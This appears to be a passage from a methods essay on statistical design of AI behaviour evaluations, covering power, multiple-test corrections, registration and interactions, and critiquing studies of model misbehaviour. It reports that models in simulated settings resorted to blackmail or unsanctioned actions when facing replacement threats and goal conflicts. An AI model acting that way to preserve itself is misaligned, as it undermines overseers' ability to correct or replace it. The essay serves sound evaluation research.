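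Järviniemi and colleagues addressed this by tuning on randomly drawn combinations of factors and keeping the changes that raised the average rate across them. In the 160-run example, about half of the tuning runs would then have no threat, so a wording that works only with the threat would have no advantage over one that works only without it. They also drew the models at random, so that the scenarios would not suit one model better than the others. The drawback is that the behaviour is rarer during tuning. Under Truth 2, the average rate over all combinations is 27.5%, compared with 50% when threat and conflict are both present.

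This makes the comparison between conditions fairer, but it does not make the scenarios more natural. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were still optimised to produce the behaviour, and that it is unclear how well the results carry over to ordinary use.

Another safeguard is to test a change that should not matter, such as replacing an unrelated sentence while keeping the threat. If this lowers the rate as much as removing the threat does, the threat is probably not the reason. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) includes a control of this kind in a study of whether models stop following an instruction after the user withdraws it. The user asks for several extra functions in a program and later cancels one. Without any reminder, the model still wrote the cancelled function in 13.5% of programs. The rate was 14.0% with an irrelevant note and 8.7% with a note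 of similar length saying that the requirement no longer applied. The reduction is therefore unlikely to come just from adding text.

### Correcting for many tests

A 2×2×2×2 design has 15 effects to test, namely four main effects and 11 interactions. If none is real and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. With 15 tests, each uses a level of 0.33%, and an estimate must be at least 2.94 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. For 80% power, the true effect must be 3.78 standard errors instead of 2.80, so detecting the same effect takes (3.78/2.80)², or about 1.82, times as many runs.

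| Tests | Chance of at least one false positive without a correction | Extra runs needed with a Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 42% |
| 15 | 54% | 82% |

A design that needed 160 runs for one test would need about 291 after correcting for 15 tests. If the budget stays at 160 runs, the smallest detectable main effect rises from 22 to 30 points.

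The two-stage plan mostly avoids this problem. The screen needs no correction if the evaluator makes no claims from it, and confirmation needs none if it tests a single contrast. However, the evaluator must use some runs on screening to narrow the list to one contrast.

Evaluators who want a list of real effects rather than one answer can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of claims that are false. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied automated systems that search for patterns in a model's behaviour. Without a correction, these systems had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%. In one remedy, a system uses half of its budget to find candidate patterns and the other half to test them on new queries. This kept the false discovery rate near the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns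 on average for the same budget. A 10% share of errors may be acceptable in a list of behaviours to investigate, but evaluators can infer little from it about any one item.

Adding even one primary contrast can change the conclusion about another. Zhu originally planned a single primary test of the cancellation note, which gave p = 0.041. Zhu later added the control with the irrelevant note, declaring it before collecting its data, and this introduced a second primary contrast. Correcting for two tests raised the original contrast's p-value to 0.083, although the corrected confidence interval still excluded zero. Zhu reports the result as borderline. The comparison between the two notes (p = 0.023) stayed below 5% after correction.

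### What to register before confirmation

Registration means recording the plan, with a date, before collecting the data it covers. For a two-stage evaluation, the evaluator should register the screening rule before the first stage and the details of the confirmation before the second. In the 160-run example, the second record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary contrast | Suppression rate with the threat minus the rate without it, with a goal conflict and without C or D |
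| Scale | Percentage points |
| Analysis | Two-sided test at the 5% level on the average of the effects in eight scenarios |
| Scoring | One named judge model, its version and its instructions |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash before the agent sees the message, each replaced by a new run |
| Stopping rule | 48 scored runs in each cell, with no test before then |

Zhu follows this pattern by naming one primary test for each experiment and labelling all other outcomes as exploratory. The primary test for the effect of the number of requirements compared eight extra functions with two. The model wrote the cancelled function 39 percentage points more often with eight (95% interval 30 to 48). Readers know that Zhu did not select this comparison from the many in the paper for its favourable result.

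The analysis needs the same protection because reasonable tests can disagree. Asjad compared the naming gains for textbook and newly written functions. The two registered tests gave p = 0.079 and 0.081, but a bootstrap interval excluded zero. Asjad kept to the registered tests and called the question undecided. The choice of analysis also affects power. If the 96 confirmation runs come from eight scenarios and the threat's effect varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, power is about 67% instead of the 90% calculated for independent runs.

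The plan should specify the judge, because the choice of judge can change the results. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) measured whether eight models encouraged simulated users who became increasingly attached to a chatbot. Two language models scored the same conversations. With one judge, 22 of 24 planned comparisons were significant, and with the other, 12 were. The judges disagreed on 10 comparisons, and in 7 of those the effects pointed in opposite directions. One judge gave the lowest score to 52% of replies, which left less room to see a difference from the control condition, while the other gave it to only 9%. Singh and colleagues also changed their statistical test after registration, and the number of tests grew from 99 to 160. They disclose both changes.

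Exclusions matter most when one condition produces more unusable runs than another. In Zhu's study, rewriting the whole conversation as a single up-to-date list of requirements removed the cancelled function from every usable program. But 6.0% of the programs in that condition were unreadable, compared with 0.2% without the rewriting. Zhu therefore repeated the main rewriting comparison, counting every unreadable program from the rewritten condition as a failure. This reduced the advantage to 7.5 points (95% interval 2.0 to 13.3).

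A stopping rule prevents the evaluator from checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment. If the threat has no effect, an evaluator who tests after 24, 48, 72 and 96 confirmation runs and stops at the first significant result has about a 13% chance of a false positive, instead of 5%. The number of runs can still vary if the evaluator accounts for the repeated checks. For one of the measurements, Zhu fixed a rule that stopped after 3 to 30 rounds, depending on how certain the classification was, and simulated its error rates before using it.

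The evaluator should also check that the registered criterion can be met. Asjad's original plan required p below 0.05 from a signed-rank test on five pairs. Five differences can have 32 patterns of signs, and the two most extreme give p = 2/32, or 0.0625, so no data could have met the criterion. Extending the study to 12 functions made significance possible, but the variation in the first five implied a smallest detectable effect of 0.065 for the textbook functions, when the actual figure was 0.133.

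Registering a design doesn't show whether a manipulation does what the evaluator intended. Asjad's first attempt to destroy the links between variables in the code only renamed the variables consistently, which left every link intact. An outside reader's doubts about a near-final draft led to the discovery of this mistake. Lin lists manipulation checks among the things to settle at the design stage. In the suppression example, the evaluator could run such a check before registering by asking a separate model whether each prompt contains a threat of replacement and whether it contains a goal conflict.

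## Judging published AI evaluations by their designs

Published evaluations often don't report which effects their designs could have detected, but a reader can usually work this out from the number of cells, the number of runs in each and the analysis. This matters most for claims about interactions, because testing every combination of factors doesn't guarantee that a study can detect an interaction between them.

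### Twelve factors and 628,653 runs

In a study published in April 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues investigated how far strategic considerations explain why models misbehave. Six of the study's twelve factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to an AI pursuing its own goals. These included a threat of replacement, a goal conflict and human oversight. The other six included instructions to act independently, the date and the amount of irrelevant material in the prompt.

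The 23 models and 11 environments formed 253 pairs. Each pair had about 2,485 runs on average, but the number ranged from 122 to 9,844 because the researchers made more runs where they expected to learn more. Within each pair, they drew the combination of factors at random for every run. Their logistic regressions included no interactions.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the twelve factors explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. The share showed no clear trend with model capability. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it to avoid misaligned behaviour and telling it whether to act independently. The most consistent trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict.

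Because the researchers randomised the factors independently, the design supports causal claims about average effects in these environments. But the averages depend on how often each level appeared. Three-quarters of the draws had a goal conflict and 89% gave the model a goal, because the researchers favoured conditions they expected to produce misbehaviour. Under Truth 2, this mix would give an average threat effect of 22.5 points, whereas equal cells would give 15.

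The most capable models in the study included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Developers have since released successors to these models, so the effect sizes describe an earlier generation.

### The interactions it left out

Järviniemi and colleagues considered it plausible that their factors interact. They ran one exploratory test of whether the fact that misbehaviour would succeed had a larger effect when the model had a goal, when there was no oversight or when the model received particular instructions about reasoning. They found nothing significant. They did not look further because they thought that interaction estimates are less certain than main-effect estimates, that many interactions would average out across models and environments, and that interactions are probably smaller than main effects.

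The first reason is weaker than usual in a study of this size. With 2,485 runs for one model in one environment and the study's mix of levels, the interaction between a replacement threat and a goal conflict has a standard error of about 5.7 points at rates near 50%. The smallest detectable interaction is then about 16 points, so the runs for one model in one environment could easily reveal the 30-point interaction in Truth 2, but not reliably a 5-point one. The researchers published their transcripts, so others can test for the interaction.

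The second reason is a good argument against estimating one pooled interaction, but it isn't evidence that the interactions are unimportant. If a threat matters more under conflict for one model and less for another, the pooled interaction can be zero even though the interaction is strong in both models.

At least one interaction seems likely, between goal conflict and the goal in the AI's instructions. A goal conflict sets the company's plans against that goal, so it should matter less in the 11% of draws that gave the model no goal. The exploratory test did not cover this interaction or the one between threat and goal conflict.

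Another check in the study suggests that additive effects miss much of the predictable behaviour. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers repeated configurations until each had 30 runs, to estimate how much of the behaviour was predictable from the configuration. Even with details specific to each environment added, the regression explained only about half of this predictable part on average. Interactions could account for some of the rest, but so could details that the regression omitted. In one environment, for example, the random choice of transcripts for the model to review had a large effect.

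### One environment in an average of eleven

The trend towards greater sensitivity to goal conflict came largely from one environment, in which a user asks an AI assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The researchers counted a failure to send it as unsanctioned behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often failed to when there was one. Many of them had asked the user for clarification first, which the researchers acknowledge could be a reasonable response to a tense situation rather than a sign of misaligned motives.

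They repeated the analysis without the four environments where the meaning of the behaviour was most debatable, including this one. The effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models and hardly changed for the other half. The direction of the effects remained consistent. Across the original environments, goals and goal conflicts increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a significant effect. The study therefore gives good evidence that goal conflict tends to increase misbehaviour in settings like these, but weak evidence that this sensitivity grows with capability.

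More runs would not have fixed this. Suppose a goal conflict raises misbehaviour by 55 points in one environment and has no effect in the other ten. The average effect is 5 points, but no environment has an effect of that size. If we treat 628,653 runs as independent and divide them equally, the standard error is about 0.13 points, which makes the average look precise. The standard error rises to 5 points, as large as the average, if we treat the eleven environments as a sample of possible situations.

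The pooled regressions resemble the first calculation because they assume that a factor has the same effect in every environment. Järviniemi and colleagues note that letting the effects vary would be more principled but would take many more environments to give precise answers. Their eleven environments came from only six basic scenarios. The pooled intervals are therefore too narrow to support a claim about new situations.

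The runs were also less informative than their number suggests. In 74 of the 253 pairs, the model never misbehaved. GPT-5 misbehaved in only one environment and Claude Opus 4.5 in two, so Claude Opus 4.5's average across eleven environments mostly reflects its behaviour in those two.

### Visible leaders and hidden orchestrators

Small cells create a different problem. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) examined whether groups of AI agents behave differently when the agent coordinating them is hidden. Each group had five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. There were six cells, because the group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader, and its instructions either included a long set of ethical principles or didn't. The first part of the experiment had 25 confirmatory runs in each cell, all using the same scenario, in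 which an automated facility makes increasingly coercive demands.

The main outcome was a "dissociation index", which rises when agents write more private monologue, use more protective language and produce less sexual content. With the ethical principles present, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher than groups with a visible leader (95% interval 0.48 to 1.55, p = 0.001).

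For an outcome measured in standard deviations, the standard error of a difference between two cells of *n* runs is about √(2/*n*). The 25-run cells give these figures:

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden against visible, with ethical principles | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Hidden against visible, averaged over both kinds of instructions | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Whether the principles change the effect of hiding the orchestrator | 0.40 | 1.1 |

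The cells were large enough to detect the reported difference, but not to show that it is similar with and without the ethical principles. Suppose that hiding the orchestrator raises the index by 0.975 with the principles and by half as much without them. Even a focused test would detect this interaction only about 23% of the time. Fukui's registered interaction test gave p = 0.56, which is weak evidence that the effect is present "regardless of alignment condition".

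The same problem affects the claim that the ethical principles reduced deliberation by the same amount in all three kinds of group. The average reduction was 1.02 standard deviations, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.15). If the true reduction were 1.3 in one kind of group and 0.7 in another, a focused comparison of the two would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

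The study's summary of its registered tests marks the predicted interaction as supported, but the F value beside it, 13.98, is for the main effect of group structure. The interaction's F was 0.58. A second index, built from the same three components with different signs, did show a significant interaction (p = 0.002), so whether the study finds an interaction depends on how it combines the components.

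Fukui attributes any difference between the hidden and visible conditions to the visibility of the agent in charge, but the instructions also differed in other ways. The visible leader was told to give instructions and make final decisions. The hidden orchestrator was told "Your statements are not directly visible to members", which is itself a reason to speak less in public and write more in private. Because of these differences, adding runs to each cell would not show that visibility caused the difference in behaviour.

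The share of private monologue rose from 22% for visible leaders to 44% for hidden orchestrators, and from 5% to 11% for the other agents. If all five agents acted about equally often, the coordinating agent accounts for roughly half of the group's increase. The rise among the other agents suggests that the instruction to the orchestrator does not fully explain the increase. But those agents also received edited messages as anonymous policy updates instead of summaries from a named leader. A cleaner comparison would give visible and hidden coordinators the same powers and messages, and change only whether the group knows who the coordinator is.

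The second part tested whether the hidden structure affected the agents' work. The groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, in cells of 20 to 25 runs, and every group found at least one error. Fukui concludes that the effects on the agents' internal states were invisible in their output. But 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The scoring method was also unlikely to reveal a problem, because it counted keywords and credited at least one error in all 60 reviews of specifications without planted errors.

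The design therefore supports only the claim that, for this model and scenario, the whole set of instructions for a hidden orchestrator produced a higher index than those for a visible leader, at least when ethical principles were present.

### A "three-way interaction" with the pairs left in

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common prompt instructions cause problems when combined. The study crossed three output formats (free-form, JSON or XML), three personas (none, generic developer or expert) and three levels of urgency (none, moderate or extreme). Five OpenAI models each attempted the same 164 programming problems once in each of the 27 conditions.

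For GPT-4o-mini, the eight prompts with a format, a persona and urgency scored on average 7.6 points lower than the separate effects predicted. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points. Jadhav and colleagues call this a three-way interaction and conclude that combined constraints degrade the model's performance.

Their prediction adds three effects to the baseline, each measured with the other two factors absent. In Yates's notation, with *f*, *p* and *u* for format, persona and urgency, the shortfall is

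*fpu* − *f* − *p* − *u* + 2(1).

A three-way interaction asks whether the interaction between two factors changes when the third is present. Its formula is

*fpu* − *fp* − *fu* − *pu* + *f* + *p* + *u* − (1).

The study's measure leaves out every prompt with exactly two factors, so it equals the sum of the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction, and cannot separate the two kinds.

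The published figures are enough to separate these parts for GPT-4o-mini. The predictions give the result for each factor alone. Subtracting those results and the eight triple combinations from the published averages for each factor level leaves the averages for the two-factor prompts.

| Part of the shortfall | Average over the combinations |
|---|---|
| Format and urgency | −10.0 points |
| Format and persona | +1.3 points |
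| Persona and urgency | +1.0 points |
| All three together | +0.1 points |
| Total | −7.6 points |

The average three-way interaction is within about 0.3 points of zero, allowing for rounding. The effect that Jadhav and colleagues attribute to all three constraints together comes, on average, from format and urgency.

"Degradation" is also misleading, because it means a shortfall from a predicted score, not from the plain prompt's score. GPT-4o-mini solved 121 problems with the plain prompt and 120 with the combination that fell 12.2 points short of its prediction. Six of the eight triple combinations did better than the plain prompt. One of them, XML with an expert persona and extreme urgency, produced the model's best score across all 27 conditions, 84.8%. The model's worst score, 70.1%, came from the generic persona alone.

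The shortfall could arise partly because two instructions fix the same mistakes, and a model can gain from fixing each mistake only once. That might explain the XML results, but it doesn't explain why combinations of JSON and urgency scored only 73% to 76%, below JSON alone (79%) or urgency alone (82% to 83%). JSON and urgency may interfere with each other.

The study reports no interval or test for the interaction. Its significance tests compare selected pairs of conditions, such as the best prompt with one constraint and the worst with three (p = 0.004). The baseline also has a weight of 2 in the shortfall formula, so if chance made GPT-4o-mini's baseline 3 points too low, all eight shortfalls would be 6 points too large. Because the shortfalls share that baseline, their having the same sign is much weaker evidence than the same result from eight separate experiments would be.

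We can roughly estimate the uncertainty from the two paired comparisons for this model, in which 26 and 28 problems changed between pass and fail. If other pairs of conditions differ on about as many problems, the average shortfall has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The interaction between format and urgency has a standard error of about 3.3 points and is about 3 standard errors from zero. This interaction is better supported than the headline result, although we singled it out only after comparing all three pairs.

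Jadhav and colleagues also found no such shortfall on average in two GPT-4.1 models and conclude that the problem depends on a model's architecture rather than its size. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two families of models are too few to test it well. The GPT-4.1 models also solved 87% to 90% of the problems with a plain prompt, which left less room for the separate instructions to help and for the predictions to be too high.

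### An interaction between −88 and 79

Failing to find an interaction does not show that there is none. *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (Helzner, 2026) gives an example from research on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. The outcome was how strongly a model's choices favoured the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

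In an initial experiment, which used GPT-4o on a task about insurance claims, this sensitivity fell as the temperature rose. There was no clear decline in a second experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on gambles with partly unknown odds. Since both the model and the task had changed, either could explain the difference. Helzner then ran the two missing combinations, with five temperatures and about 300 choices at each. The numbers below are the estimated changes in sensitivity per unit of temperature.

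| Model | Insurance | Gambles | Difference between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −30.8 | −48.0 | −17.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.6 | −18.8 | −15.2 |

The two differences are almost equal, so the estimated interaction is close to zero, with a median of −1.8. But its 90% interval runs from −88 to 79, so the data are compatible with an interaction much larger than any of the four slopes, in either direction. In a later essay, *Factorial Synthesis* (2026), Helzner writes that the result is uninformative and shouldn't be read as a small interaction.

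To claim that there is practically no interaction, an evaluator has to decide in advance what range of interaction sizes is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it. If the limit here were 15, about half of GPT-4o's slope on the insurance task, the interval would have to be less than a fifth of its current width, even with an estimate of exactly zero. That would take about 31 times as much data.

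The design gives somewhat better evidence about the models, but it is not conclusive either. GPT-4o's slope was negative with a probability of at least 98% on both tasks, compared with 56% and 77% for Claude's. These figures describe each model separately. The probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's was about 80% on each task.

GPT-4o was also tested at temperatures up to 1.5, and Claude only up to 1.0. When Helzner left out the highest setting, the probability of a decline for GPT-4o on the gambles fell to 77%, the same as Claude's. The clear contrast between the two models on that task therefore depends on a temperature at which only GPT-4o was tested.

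### Removing the threat and the conflict

A focused comparison can avoid some of these problems. Järviniemi and colleagues built on *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic report by Lynch and colleagues in which models resorted to blackmail in simulated settings when facing replacement. Lynch and colleagues studied the causes with ablations, removing parts of a scenario, including the threat to the AI and the goal conflict, to see whether the behaviour changed.

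If a scenario contains both the threat and the conflict, removing the threat gives the simple effect *ab* − *b*, and removing the conflict gives *ab* − *a*. The next table shows the effects these removals would show in the suppression example, including for the pattern in which each factor separately adds 15 points.

| True pattern | Drop after removing the threat | Drop after removing the conflict | Drop after removing both |
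|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 1 (only the threat matters) | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| Truth 2 (both are needed) | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Each adds 15 points | 15 points | 15 points | 30 points |

Removing only the threat gives the same result under Truth 1 and Truth 2. This result shows that the threat contributes to the behaviour in that scenario, but not whether a threat would be enough by itself. To find that out, the evaluator has to compare runs with only the threat to runs with neither factor.

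When a report includes all three removals, the reader can calculate the interaction by adding the first two drops and subtracting the third. This gives 0, 30 and 0 points in the three rows. The result is as uncertain as any other interaction estimate, so it can remain doubtful even when each of the three drops is clear.

Like Lynch and colleagues, Järviniemi and colleagues found that threats and goal conflicts both increased misbehaviour on average. This is useful support because their way of tuning the scenarios made circular results less likely. The replication is only partly independent, since three of the eleven environments were adapted from the Anthropic scenario. Average effects also don't show whether either factor alone is enough to cause misbehaviour.

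### The criticism of missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too heavily on anecdote, and that AI researchers should learn from these mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues summarise the criticism as being that research on misaligned behaviour often lacks clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

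Ablations partly address this criticism, because the same scenario without the threat is a control for the threat. But removing a threat also removes several emails or paragraphs, so a further control should replace them with equally dramatic material that contains no threat. Even a well-controlled effect of a threat doesn't show that the model wants to preserve itself, because it might be following the plot that the story suggests.

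Järviniemi and colleagues say that the criticism influenced their methods, and they do not try to rebut it. They registered their research questions, varied the factors independently and measured effects instead of presenting striking transcripts. They also write "unsanctioned behaviour" instead of "misaligned behaviour", since the latter implies that a model acts on values different from ours.

They concede that this leaves open whether the behaviour is strategic. Their study can't settle that because it has no explicit account of what a model believes about its situation or which outcomes it is trying to bring about. For example, some assistants asked for clarification before sending the email. A factorial design can show that a goal conflict made them hesitate, but not whether they were protecting a goal or being careful.

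### Checks for a reader

A reader can apply most of these checks with the published cell results and a calculator:

1. Write the main claim as a contrast between cells, and check that the study ran every cell with a non-zero weight.
2. Read the prompts for the cells side by side and list everything that differs besides the named factor.
3. Calculate the standard error of that contrast and multiply it by 2.8. If the result is larger than any plausible effect, a null result means little and a significant one is probably exaggerated.
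4. When a study describes an effect as uniform, independent or additive, look for an interval around the interaction. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough.
5. Recalculate any "interaction" from the cell rates to see which combinations it includes.
6. Count the scenarios as well as the runs, and see whether the result survives without the scenario that has the largest effect.
7. Check whether the score could have changed at all. Rates of 0% or 100% in every cell may reflect the difficulty of the task or the scoring rule.
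8. For an average effect, find out how often each level of the other factors appeared and whether that mix resembles the deployment in question.
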